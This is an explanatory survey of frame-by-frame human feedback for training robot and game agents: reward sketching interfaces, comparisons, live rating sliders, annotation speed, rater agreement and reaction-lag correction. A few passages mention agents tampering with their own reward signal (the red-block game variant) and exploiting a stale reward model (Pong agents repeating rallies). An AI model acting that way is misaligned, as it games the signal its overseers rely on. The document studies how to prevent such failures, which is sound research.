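# Frame-by-frame human feedback on agent behaviour in video: interfaces, annotators and reward quality

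## What is frame-level feedback, and what is it for?

Frame-level feedback is a human rating attached to every frame, or nearly every frame, of a video in which a robot or a game-playing program attempts a task. People give it by drawing a curve over the video's timeline, or by moving a slider, wheel or mouse while the video plays. Researchers then train a neural network to predict the ratings, use it to rate other videos, and train the robot or game player on those predicted ratings. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task from numerical rewards. Frame-level feedback suits tasks whose reward is hard to write as a formula. In a simulator, a few lines of code can check whether one block rests on another. A real robot provides only camera images and sensor readings, and a programmer would struggle to write a rule that detects when a block is about to slip,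 though a person can see it at a glance.

### One robot, one video

A robot arm that has to put a green block on a red one illustrates most of the vocabulary. The example uses numbers from *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, in which Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) set a real arm this task at DeepMind. The agent is the program that controls the arm. Ten times a second it receives images and sensor readings and chooses an action, here a velocity for the gripper and a command to open or close the fingers. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. An episode is one attempt at the task. At DeepMind an episode lasted 20 seconds, or 200 steps, unless the arm had to stop early for safety. With one image per step, the recording is a video of 200 frames.

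A reward is a number for each step, high when the attempt is going well. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects as much reward as possible over the episode as a whole. That total is the return. Writing r₁ for the reward at the first frame, r₂ for the next and so on,

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ¹⁹⁹·r₂₀₀

where γ, the discount, is a number slightly below 1 that makes late rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward at frame 170 enters the sum with a weight of about 0.18. If the only reward comes once the block is in place, the opening seconds have little to go on, and an agent that never places the block has nothing to learn from. Rewards for reaching the block, gripping it and carrying it across would fill the gap, and frame-level feedback is one way to get them.

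No one can rate every frame an agent will produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which rules out using human ratings directly as the reward. Instead, a reward model, which is a network trained on human feedback, predicts the reward of frames nobody has rated.

### Four verdicts on the same video

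Suppose that in the stacking video, the gripper closes on the green block at frame 60, lifts it, and lets it slip at frame 110. It grips the block again at frame 150, and from frame 170 to the end, the green block sits on the red one. An annotator could record a verdict on this video in at least four forms. The last column of the table follows *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which describes each form of feedback by its choice set, the set of answers the person can give.

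| Form of feedback | What the annotator enters | Answers to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Success label | Success | Two |
| Comparison with a second video, in which the arm stacks the block at the first try | The second video is better | Three or four, counting "equal" and "cannot compare" |
| Mark on a key moment | Frame 170 | 200 frames |
| Value for every frame | A curve that climbs to 0.6, falls to 0.2 after frame 110, and ends at 0.9 | 200 numbers between 0 and 1 |

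The success label takes almost no effort to give, but *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) notes that it implies some frames of the episode show success without indicating which. It also does not record the slip at frame 110. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this harms robot training, where a single episode often contains competent stretches, detours, repeated fumbling and useful recoveries. An agent that copies the whole recording also copies the avoidable mistakes, but discarding the recording loses the useful recoveries.

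Comparisons are the most common form. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. They chose comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. Getting from choices to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. If R_A and R_B are the predicted rewards summed over clips A and B, the model takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

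exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

and training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A difference of 1 between the two sums corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of preferring the better clip. Only the sums enter the formula, so a single comparison gives no hint as to which frames made clip A better. The reward model has to work that out from many overlapping clips.

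A mark on a key moment shows exactly when it happened. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a platform for collecting several kinds of feedback, gives the example of an agent that must pick up a key and unlock a door, where an annotator marks just those two steps. In the stacking video, one mark at frame 170 separates the 169 frames without success from the 31 frames with it. To record the slip as well, the annotator would need a second mark and some way to show that it is negative.

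Giving every frame a value records the slip, the lost progress and the recovery. A reward sketch is a curve of these values, drawn over the timeline of a recorded video so that its height rates the agent at each moment. A simpler variant replaces the graded height with sparse labels, a few categories such as good, neutral and unsafe. Sparse labels on each frame would show the slip but would not distinguish an arm reaching for the block from an arm holding it just above its target.

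Konyushkova and colleagues describe per-frame labels as precise but laborious to produce. Their precision also makes them harder to keep consistent. If one annotator puts a firm grip at 0.4 and another puts it at 0.6, the reward model receives contradictory numbers for the same picture. Per-frame labels therefore need calibration, so that a given value means the same thing across videos, sessions and annotators. Success labels hardly need it. Cabi and colleagues say that sketching a reward curve works for tasks where people can reliably compare two moments of a video, but they expect trouble where speed matters or where the movement is cyclical, as in walking.

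### Why 200 values are not 200 judgements

A video with 200 rated frames gives far less than 200 times as much information as a single success label, because neighbouring frames are only a tenth of a second apart. The arm barely moves between frame 91 and frame 92, so anyone who knows the height of the curve at the first can guess it at the second. In the example, the annotator made decisions at perhaps six or seven turning points and drew the rest of the curve to connect them.

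Errors also come in runs. An annotator who notices the slip half a second late gives five frames in a row too much credit. By a rule of thumb from survey statistics, n values whose errors have an average correlation of ρ estimate a mean about as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent values. For 200 frames, that is fewer than ten independent values at a correlation of only 0.1, and about two at 0.5. These correlations are illustrative, and fitting a reward model is not the same as estimating a mean, but the calculation shows that the number of labelled frames can greatly overstate the amount of independent information. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) obtained about 20,000 reward values for a game agent from 500 sketches, and the number of sketches is the better guide to how much human judgement went in. Christiano and colleagues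 found the same effect with comparisons, where longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame.

If a team splits frames at random between training and test sets, it will test its reward model on near-copies of the training images, and the score will overstate the model's performance. Each episode therefore has to go entirely into one set. Cabi and colleagues kept about a tenth of their rated episodes for validation.

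Several robot projects from 2025 and 2026 go further and ask people only for the few decisions, while software fills in the frames. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark where each part of a task ends and which stretches go badly. If k of the task's K parts are complete and a fraction p of the current one is done, the height is (k + p)/K. A robot halfway through the seventh of nine steps in assembling a model aeroplane is at 6.5/9, and falls back to 6/9 if it drops the screw. In a trial with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, reviewers accepted 90 per cent of these annotations without revision, against 76 per cent when annotators assigned numerical scores directly, and annotating a minute of video took 1.5 minutes on average instead of 2.6. Reviewers accepted annotations that followed the protocol, so the trial shows that marks are quicker to make and more likely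 to follow the protocol, but not that the resulting heights are more accurate. The formula also assumes that finished parts stay finished, which is false at frame 110 of the stacking video, where the slip undoes the grip as well.

Similar schemes differ mainly in what the person marks. *SARM* (2025) interpolates linearly between the marked boundaries of a task's parts. For *Event2Reward* (2026), annotators record events such as stalls and setbacks, with their times. For *FLORA* (2026), they fill in one table per episode, and software uses it to label each frame. At 30 frames a second, a 20-second episode yields 600 labels, all derived from the judgements in that one table.

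### From ratings to a trained agent

A rated video trains nothing by itself. The ratings do their work in a loop, which Cabi and colleagues ran for the stacking task in these steps:

1. Record. A person steers the arm by remote control through some attempts at the task. These go into a store with everything else the robot has done, including attempts at other tasks and random movements. The store for this experiment held about 37,900 episodes, or 193 hours.
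2. Rate a small share. Annotators sketched 1,201 episodes for stacking, about 3 per cent of the store.
3. Train a reward model on the sketches.
4. Label the remaining recordings. The reward model assigns a stacking reward to every frame in the store, whatever the robot was trying to do at the time.
5. Train a policy on the labelled store, without moving the arm.
6. Run the new policy on the arm, record the results, and return to the second step.

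The DeepMind team repeated the cycle two or three times. The agent from the first round picked up the green block and dropped it, the next tried to stack, and the third succeeded. The final agent stacked the blocks in 60 per cent of trials with familiar blocks and in 40 per cent with unfamiliar ones. Step 4 accounts for much of this, because it made thousands of unrelated recordings useful without further rating. When the team trained a policy on the stacking recordings alone, with the same reward model, success fell to zero in both conditions. Each condition had only ten starting positions, so the percentages are coarse, but a fall from six in ten to none is hard to attribute to chance.

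People have to keep giving feedback because a better policy takes the arm into situations that the first batch of ratings never covered. When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on clips from the beginning of training, some agents playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally over and over. To guard against this, Rahtz and colleagues collected a second batch of feedback. After 500 sketches of videos with random actions, they had people sketch 200 more videos, half built to get the highest possible reward from the current reward model and half the lowest. A learned simulator generated these videos, so a person could rate an agent falling off a ledge before any agent had actually done so.

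### Feedback on recordings and feedback during learning

In the loop above, people rate recordings of episodes that are already over. An annotator can scrub through the video, moving it forwards and backwards with the cursor, and see how the attempt ends before rating how it began. A colleague can rate the same video a month later as a check.

The older practice is to rate the agent while it learns. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which a person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the key presses and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up expected future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences. People without programming experience could train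 agents this way. In Tetris, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. They learned faster than the programs Knox and Stone compared them with, though some of those programs cleared far more lines after hundreds or thousands of games.

Feedback during learning takes effect at once and needs little equipment. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) points out that marking a recording requires an interface to display it, whereas a person beside a running robot needs only a button. However, the rater cannot pause or go back. Any live rating, given while the video or the agent runs at its own speed, also has a reaction lag, the delay between an event on screen and the resulting change in the rating. TAMER corrects for this by spreading the credit for a key press over the preceding moments. The rater's standards may also change as the agent improves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen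 (2025) found that, in ratings from 50 people who had guided agents in this way, similar behaviour received widely different scores, which they attributed largely to rising expectations.

The two settings can overlap. A person may rate a recording live, by moving a slider as it plays. In another DeepMind experiment, where a robot learned to plug a USB key into a computer, a person sketched rewards for finished episodes while the policy was still training on the same robot. After 100 rated demonstrations and about 65 further sketches, the agent's success rate passed 80 per cent within eight hours.

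### From key presses to curves

The method developed in three steps over ten years. TAMER, in 2009, drew on earlier work with robotic and simulated dogs and showed that a program could learn a model of a person's approval from key presses. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips instead of rating the agent as it ran, and trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots with feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. In 2019 Cabi and colleagues returned to moment-by-moment rating, with a person drawing a curve over a recording. Much of the work since then has tried to produce the curve without a person. *Large Reward Models* (2026), for instance, treats later frames of successful recordings as further along than earlier ones. In the stacking video, this rule would score frame 120, where the block lies where it fell, above frame 100, where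 the gripper holds it securely.

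## How does an annotator draw a reward curve over a video?

The annotator sees the video at the top of the screen and an empty strip, the sketching area, below it. The strip's horizontal axis runs from the episode's first frame to its last, and its vertical axis runs from worst at the bottom to best at the top. Moving the mouse over the strip scrubs the video to the frame at the cursor's horizontal position. Holding the mouse button down while moving also draws a line, so the same movement selects each frame and rates it.

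For the stacking video, in which the gripper drops the green block once before placing it, the work might go as follows:

1. Look. Sweep the cursor across the strip without pressing the button, and see that the block slips once but ends up in place.
2. Draw. Go back to the left edge, press the button and drag to the right, raising the line as the gripper nears the block and closes on it.
3. Find the slip. Move back and forth over a few frames until frame 110 is on the screen, and drop the line there.
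4. Finish the curve. Raise the line again through the second grip, and bring it to the height for success at frame 170.
5. Correct and submit. Draw again over any stretch that looks wrong, then send the sketch off.

DeepMind researchers documented two versions of this interface, one for a robot arm and one for a game agent.

### A robot arm, rated from 0 to 1

Cabi and colleagues published their version in 2019 and revised it in 2020. They recorded a Sawyer, an industrial robot arm, using a two-finger gripper over a basket 35 centimetres square. Three cameras were mounted around the robot's cage and three on its wrist. The arm had to lift a green object, stack a green object on a red one, or lift a cloth. The rigid objects varied in shape and size, so no single gripper position indicated success.

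The curve's height, from 0 to 1, shows how much progress towards the goal the annotator perceives. A green band at the top of the strip marks success, and annotators had to draw the curve inside it for every frame in which the robot had achieved the goal. Each drawing therefore records a progress score and a yes-or-no judgement of success for every frame. In training, the team treated heights above 0.85 as success.

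Annotators sketched reward curves for 894 episodes of lifting the green object, 1,201 of stacking and 585 of lifting the cloth. They did this over several rounds, starting with randomly chosen demonstrations, in which a person steered the arm, and later drawing mostly over the agents' attempts. Demonstrations are easy to rate because most show the task done properly, though about 15 per cent of the stored ones failed.

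### A game agent, rated from −10 to 10

Rahtz and colleagues (2022) used a three-dimensional game in which an agent moves around an arena and eats apples by getting close to them. The agent sees the arena from a first-person view, in images of 96 by 72 pixels. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button.

The game has two variants, each with its own hazard. In the first, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the second, the game uses the distance between two red blocks in the arena to transmit a reward to the agent. If the agent knocks a block out of position, it corrupts this signal, so this variant is a small model of a system tampering with its own controls. Both variants come in three sizes, and a larger arena leaves more room to avoid the hazard.

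The videos for rating came from a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts the agent's next images from earlier images and a sequence of actions. To train it, 20 contractors played the game for 8 hours each and produced about 15,000 episodes. The simulator's images were sometimes blurred or distorted, which made them harder to rate.

The strip runs from −10 at the bottom to 10 at the top, with guide lines at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. Below 0, the drawing rules allowed only −10. Written rules tied the guide lines to the agent's distance from an apple, so contractors had less freedom to choose a height than the annotators of the robot videos did. The team rescaled the curves to between −1 and 1 for training.

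A scale with negative values makes sense for a game with hazards. On a scale from 0 to 1, an arm that has not started and an arm that has just knocked both blocks out of reach might both get 0. On the apple scale, an agent facing a blank wall gets 0, while an agent about to fall gets −10.

Contractors rated clips of 50 frames. Rahtz and colleagues told them that drawing the right curve in one go was very hard, and to go over it a few times until it looked right. The researchers also set a limit of two minutes per video.

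### How many frames a minute?

Cabi and colleagues state that one annotator can rate hundreds of frames per minute, but they give no timings to support this. At 200 frames per minute, the lowest rate that fits their description, a full episode of 200 frames would take one minute.

Rahtz and colleagues give inconsistent timings. They say a sketch takes about 90 seconds, or 33 frames a minute for a 50-frame clip. Their table of data requirements lists 500 sketches in 8 hours and 200 in 2 hours, an average of about 51 seconds each. At 90 seconds each, those 700 sketches would have taken 17.5 hours, not 10. The table also lists about 25,000 reward values for the 700 sketches, although 50 values per sketch would make 35,000. Some clips may have been shorter than 50 frames, or the team may have discarded some values.

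| Basis of the estimate | Time per sketch | Frames rated per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Cabi and colleagues, "hundreds of frames" | 1 minute or less for 200 frames | 200 or more |
| Rahtz and colleagues, stated time per sketch | 90 seconds for 50 frames | 33 |
| Rahtz and colleagues, sketches and hours in the table | 51 seconds for 50 frames | 58 |
| Rahtz and colleagues, reward values and hours in the table | 51 seconds for about 36 values | 42 |

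Whichever estimate is right for the apple game, the robot figure is several times higher. Part of the gap may come from measuring speed in frames per minute. If an annotator's time depends mainly on looking, deciding and correcting, a long video need not take much longer than a short one. A 200-frame video that also took 51 seconds would work out to 233 frames a minute, in line with the claim for the robot. But the two rounds of apple sketches are evidence against this explanation. Contractors took about 58 seconds per 40-value sketch in the first round and 36 seconds per 25-value sketch in the second. That is about 42 values a minute both times, as we would expect if time depended on the number of frames. The totals are rounded, and a different contractor may have done each round, so the match could be a coincidence.

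The number of frames an annotator covers per minute also depends on the camera's frame rate. The closest measured equivalent to freehand drawing is the direct numerical scoring that Cao and colleagues timed at NVIDIA, which took 2.6 minutes of work per minute of video. NVIDIA's recordings ran at 30 frames a second, so annotators covered nearly 700 frames a minute, even though direct scoring was the slowest of the four methods in the trial. The DeepMind robot recorded ten frames a second, so 200 frames a minute corresponds to 3 minutes of work per minute of video, a little slower than the NVIDIA annotators.

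The annotation time per minute of footage is strangely high for the apple game. An episode of 900 steps lasts about 15 seconds, so if the clips showed every step, 50 frames would cover less than one second of play. A contractor who spent 51 seconds on such a clip would be working at a rate of about an hour per minute of play. A pilot on a project's own videos would give a better estimate of the time per sketch than any of these rates.

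The estimates still give an idea of how long sketching takes. The 2,680 sketches for the three robot tasks would take about 45 hours at one minute each, or about 150 hours at 58 frames a minute. Sketching all 37,900 episodes in the store used for the stacking task would take more than 600 hours even at the faster rate.

### What scrubbing buys and what it costs

An annotator who scrubs can pause the video by holding the mouse still, for example when it is unclear whether the fingers have closed on the block. Scrubbing also removes most of the timing error in live ratings, because the cursor's horizontal position sets both the frame on the screen and the point on the curve. A person who reacts slowly still draws the drop at the frame where it happens, and if they overshoot, they can go back and redraw.

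Knowing how an attempt ends can be a disadvantage when rating its beginning. Suppose the first grip in the stacking video looks firm until frame 110. An annotator who has already seen the slip may mark the grip down from frame 60. The reward models in both DeepMind studies had no memory of earlier frames and no access to later ones, so they would have had to learn a low value for frames that look like a good grip.

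The longer the video, the less precisely an annotator can draw the curve. On a strip 1,000 pixels wide, for example, each frame of a 50-frame clip has 20 pixels and each frame of a 200-frame episode has 5. A two-minute video at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames, so more than three share each pixel and an annotator cannot pick out one frame without zooming in. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind researchers used a similar sketching interface to rate agents that follow typed instructions in a simulated room. Full episodes of up to two minutes were slower and harder to annotate because they demanded more concentration and dexterity. The researchers therefore cut everything before the instruction and showed at most 60 seconds of what followed. This lost little, because more than 95 per cent of human players' episodes ended within that time.

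All this going back and forth takes time, and Rahtz and colleagues call their contractors' tasks extremely monotonous. In the first round, one contractor drew 500 curves in 8 hours, about one a minute. In one round of feedback, contractors reported mild motion sickness, which the team traced to a delay in the interface's response. A virtual-reality headset can have a similar effect when the first-person view lags behind the viewer's own movement.

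The contractors had given informed consent and earned a fixed hourly rate, so they did not lose money by slowing down. For repeat studies, Rahtz and colleagues recommend good pay, as many breaks as people want, and many contractors rather than long sessions. However, with more annotators, more people have to agree on what a given height on the curve means. The pace also depends on the project. In DeepMind's USB experiment, the annotator drew only about one curve every seven minutes.

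### Tasks that do not suit a curve

Cabi and colleagues do not explain why they expect trouble with speed and with repetitive movements such as walking, but the interface suggests some reasons.

An annotator who scrubs through a video controls its playback speed by hand, so they can't see how fast the robot is moving. A frame of a hammer just above a nail looks the same whether or not the hammer is moving fast enough to drive the nail in. Watching the video at normal speed first would help the annotator, but a reward model that receives one frame at a time would still lack the speed information needed to explain the rating.

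A walking robot repeats the same posture with every stride, and no frame shows the task completed. If the curve rises with the distance covered, the tenth stride gets a higher value than the first, although the two may look identical. If the curve stays level while the robot walks well, it contains little more information than a single label for the whole video. An annotator could rate balance or smoothness instead, but the curve would then no longer measure progress.

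Rahtz and colleagues had a related problem with tasks in several stages. Their contractors drew a separate rise for every apple and returned the curve to 0 once the apple had disappeared, so its height did not show how many apples the agent had eaten. A single curve for the whole task would show this, but the annotator would have to remember everything that had happened in the episode so far, which is difficult when they see 50 frames at a time.

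### From drawing to marking

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* found that graded curves were too slow to draw and that their heights could not be made consistent across instructions and annotators. It kept the strip and the scrubbing but simplified the drawing. If the player succeeded, the annotator drew a small spike into the green region at the moment of success, which gave a success label with a time attached. Otherwise, the curve stayed below the green region.

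Graded curves remained workable for Rahtz and colleagues two years later, probably because they had only one task and could write down what each height meant. The simulated room had more than a dozen kinds of instruction, from lifting an object to answering a question about its colour, and it is hard to say what a height of 0.4 would mean for a partly answered question.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the same group, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, replaced the line with clicks. Annotators browsed five-minute recordings and clicked on moments when the agent made progress or slipped back. The stacking video would take four clicks, for the first grip, the slip, the second grip and the finished stack. Annotators averaged 14 marks per recording, or one every 21 seconds. They covered 364,690 episodes, some 30,000 hours of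 footage, whereas the 2,680 robot sketches cover at most 15 hours. Much of that difference must come from the budget, so we can't use it to work out how much faster clicking is. Clicking also loses detail, because a click records that things got better or worse but not by how much.

There seems to be no published tool from 2025 or 2026 for sketching reward curves freehand, though laboratories may well use such tools internally. The closest published interface is in *ACAP* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robots. Annotators step through the original frames, switch between cameras and mark when the robot first reaches each milestone. In a task with four flowers and a vase, each flower released in the vase is worth 25 per cent. The interface draws the resulting progress curve beside the video, and annotators check it. They can also give intermediate scores and add notes. They do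 not see which policy they are rating, which should prevent them from favouring one.

*ATLAS* (2026) is a tool for marking where each action in a robot recording begins and ends. It displays three camera views and can add plots of the forces on the robot and how wide the gripper is open. These plots would also help annotators draw reward curves, because a loosening grip may show up in the force before it is visible on camera. To compare *ATLAS* with other tools, its developers gave twelve people with little experience up to ten minutes to practise, then timed them on three videos. Neither Cabi and colleagues nor Rahtz and colleagues report such a timed comparison for sketching.

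In the NVIDIA trial, marking only the boundaries between parts of a task took 1.1 minutes per minute of video, less than half the time direct scoring took. Reviewers accepted 96 per cent of these annotations without revision. But boundaries alone do not record a failure within an unfinished part. When annotators also marked the bad stretches, Cao and colleagues measured a total of 1.5 minutes per minute of video.

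Even that may be too slow for a large group of robots. Zhai and colleagues had two operators supervise twelve robots at once, which produce twelve minutes of footage every minute when all are running. To keep up, a team would need 18 annotators at the rate for marking boundaries and bad stretches, or 36 at the three minutes of work per minute of footage that Cabi and colleagues' claim allows. Zhai and colleagues conclude that manual inspection does not scale to this setting, so they use a model to divide the recordings into useful and harmful stretches and reserve their operators' time for taking over when a robot gets into difficulty.

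## How do sliders and other live rating tools work?

Rating a video while it plays takes one minute per minute of footage, about a third of the time that Cabi and colleagues' claim allows for sketching. But every rating lags by the rater's reaction time, which researchers have to correct for.

### A mouse over a window

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, had people rate game agents during training. The person watches the agent play and holds the mouse over a rating window, without clicking. The position of the cursor gives a value at every decision step, and the system adds this value to the reward from the game itself:

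reward at step t = human rating at step t + game reward at step t

In one of the three tasks, an agent searches a maze for treasure and sees only the part it has explored. It gains 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 for each step, so the score doesn't indicate which way to go until the agent succeeds, but the human rating can. The researchers recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithm, and told them only to assess the agent's performance. Each person gave 10 minutes of feedback per task.

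Earlier systems for live feedback, including TAMER, took key presses or button clicks. Zhang and colleagues prefer hovering for four reasons:

- Choosing the right key can distract people from the agent, whereas hovering lets them rate without interruption.
- A cursor can express values between good, neutral and bad.
- The agent can learn at every step instead of waiting for the next press.
- With a rating at every moment, one fixed delay can match ratings to steps. A key press leaves open which of the preceding steps the person meant.

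The first reason rests on earlier research into ways of interacting with a screen. For the second, Zhang and colleagues plot one person's ratings on the same task with both interfaces, and the cursor ratings spread over many more values. This shows that people use the range, but not that they can reliably tell 0.5 from 0.6. The agent experiments do not isolate the effect of the interface, because the key-press system used for comparison also handled delay differently and its agent maximised predicted human feedback directly, without the game's own reward.

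The third reason has a drawback, because a cursor at rest keeps producing values even when nobody is watching, so a distracted person's last rating continues to count as if it were new. TAMER, by contrast, does not learn from silence because, as Knox and Stone point out, the trainer may have stopped paying attention or even left.

### Three tools for tracing emotion

Psychologists and computer scientists who study emotion have long asked people to rate videos as they play. *PAGAN* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2019) presents a website where researchers can set up such a task and send participants a link. It offers three rating tools, all controlled with the up and down keys, and the space bar pauses the video. The video also pauses when the participant switches to another browser tab, which removes one source of stale ratings.

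RankTrace draws the rater's input as a line with no upper or lower limit. The whole line stays on the screen, so the rater can compare the present moment with everything they have entered so far. The original version used a wheel for input. In PAGAN, the cursor speeds up while the rater holds a key down, which makes large changes quicker to enter.

GTrace has a scale with fixed ends, divided by lines like those on a seven-point questionnaire. When the cursor stops, it leaves a mark that slowly fades, so only recent ratings remain visible.

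BTrace records only whether things are getting better or worse. Each press counts as +1 or −1 and leaves a green or red blob that stays on the screen.

The tools would give different results if people used them to rate progress in the stacking video. With RankTrace, the line would climb at the first grip, fall at the slip and end higher than before. With GTrace, a rater who had put the first grip at the top of the scale could not rate the finished stack any higher. With BTrace, a rater would press four times, three up and one down, at the same moments as the four clicks in the Interactive Agents Team's marking interface.

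RankTrace's scale has no limits, so annotators can't run out of room, but the same height can mean different things on different lines. Researchers usually deal with this by rescaling each line so that its lowest point becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This would be a serious mistake for rewards, because a robot arm that only brushed the block would get a 1 at its best moment, the same as an arm that completed the stack. The rescaled line still shows which moments of an episode were better than others, but comparing episodes would require more information, such as a success label for each.

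### How well do people agree with each tool?

To compare the tools, Melhart and colleagues had 36 people each rate arousal, or how exciting or calm each moment seemed, in three videos of about two minutes, which produced 108 traces. The videos were footage of the shooting game *Apex Legends*, a trailer for the television series *Game of Thrones*, and a conversation between a person and an angry virtual character. The website randomly assigned a tool for each video. The researchers discarded about 15 per cent of the traces because they had almost no entries or covered less than a minute of viewing.

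They then divided each trace into windows of three seconds. For RankTrace and GTrace, they calculated two values per window, the average height and the average change. For BTrace, they added up the presses. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

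| Tool and value compared | Game footage | Trailer | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankTrace, average change | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| RankTrace, average height | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| GTrace, average change | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| GTrace, average height | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| BTrace, sum of presses | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

All of these are low, since content analysts commonly want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions. The figures offer only weak support for Melhart and colleagues' conclusion in favour of unbounded traces compared by their changes. Using the better figure for each tool, RankTrace beat GTrace by 0.02 on the game and 0.05 on the trailer, but did worse on the conversation. BTrace had the highest agreement on the game. Averaged over the three videos, the better figures are 0.13 for both RankTrace and GTrace and 0.15 for BTrace. With only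 8 to 14 traces behind each figure, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Participants had clearer preferences. Sixteen named RankTrace the most intuitive tool and four named it the least intuitive. BTrace was the least popular tool despite having the best single agreement figure, with five votes for most intuitive and 17 for least.

The choice of video affected agreement more than the choice of tool did. Annotators barely agreed on the conversation video, which 22 people named the least interesting of the three. Robot projects may have the same problem, because their footage is often slow and repetitive. However, people should agree more about progress on a visible task, such as whether a gripper has dropped a block, than about how exciting a trailer is, because arousal is partly a matter of taste.

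In a larger study with RankTrace, live raters rarely moved the line. *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) reports on 124 people who played nine short games and rated their own arousal. Because the researchers judged that rating while playing would be too demanding, each person played a game for two minutes, then rated a replay for two minutes before going on to the next game. This produced more than 37 hours of rated video. The trace stayed level to within 10 per cent in about 77 per cent of the three-second windows, so live ratings, like sketches, contain far fewer judgements than numbers.

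Data cleaning showed that most of the people with unusual traces had had technical trouble or had misunderstood the task, marking good and bad events instead of high and low arousal. Someone rating a robot could make the opposite mistake and raise the line at a spectacular failure because it was exciting.

### Rating how human an opponent seems

Emotion researchers have also used these tools to judge the behaviour of computer-controlled game characters, which is closer to rating an agent. In *Trace It Like You Believe It*, Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues (2021) studied a game in which an opponent chases the player through a maze. The opponent moves faster and more erratically when its simulated frustration is high. People played for a minute, watched a replay, and used RankTrace or BTrace to rate from moment to moment how believable the opponent was. Each person did this twice. The researchers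 defined believable as playing the way a human would in that situation.

The study began with 89 participants and 137 rated replays, but only 77 replays remained after cleaning. Many participants had made fewer than ten entries or had not finished, and some of the remaining traces differed too much from the others. RankTrace lost 36 of its 73 replays and BTrace lost 24 of 64. Researchers running an online study with live rating may need to collect nearly twice as many recordings as they expect to use.

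Pacheco and colleagues used the surviving ratings to train models to predict which of two neighbouring three-second windows a person had rated higher. The models' inputs were data from the game, such as the distance between the opponent and the player. At the best setting for each tool, the models were right 72.5 per cent of the time with BTrace and 67.9 per cent with RankTrace, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The difference between the tools was not statistically significant.

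The same researchers also tested whether moment-to-moment ratings matched people's overall opinion. In *Discrete versus Ordinal Time-Continuous Believability Assessment* (2021), players chose the more believable of their two opponents at the end of the session. With BTrace, the difference in the number of highly rated windows correlated with this choice at up to 0.74. None of the correlations for RankTrace was significant. Only 27 people had complete, usable data, 16 of them with BTrace. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing between two opponents is more like BTrace's up-or-down ratings than RankTrace's line, and that their way of counting high and low windows may have put RankTrace at a disadvantage.

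They suggest that a binary question suits believability because people can decide whether the behaviour looks human at that moment, while a line suits arousal because arousal rises and falls by degrees. If that is right, a robot project might use two keys for "safe or unsafe" and a slider for progress.

The ratings plausibly followed the opponent's behaviour, and were higher when it was chasing the player and lower when the player stood idle. With either tool, they also tended to rise as the minute went on. Arousal also rose during most of the games in the AGAIN data, which Melhart and colleagues attribute to the games getting harder. Whatever the cause, ratings that rise with time are a problem for a reward model, because it could learn to reward the passing of time instead of progress.

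*Predictive Models and Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2023) used ratings to guide a game agent's behaviour by building a model of believability into the agent. Its user study suggests that this method can make agents more believable.

### Why a late rating lands on the wrong frame

Live ratings lag behind the video because the person has to see an event, judge it and move a hand before the rating changes. At ten frames a second, a one-second lag puts the rating ten frames late. The rating for a grasp that lasts from frame 60 to frame 64 would appear at frames 70 to 74, when the arm may already be lifting the block. A reward model trained on the uncorrected ratings would learn to reward the lift based on the rating meant for the grasp.

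Key presses and continuous traces need different corrections. A key press happens at one instant, so the system has to match it to one or more earlier steps.

To spread a key press over several steps, TAMER's designers assume a distribution for the reaction lag. If a step began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it, its share of the credit is the probability that the lag lies between a and b:

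credit for the step = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

where f is the assumed probability density of the lag. The shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, because they assume no one can respond faster than that.

Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press over recent actions in Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car takes an action about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for people to judge each one separately. Knox and Stone assumed that every lag between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each. In Tetris, the agent made less than one move a second, so people could judge each move separately and the credit did not need to be spread.

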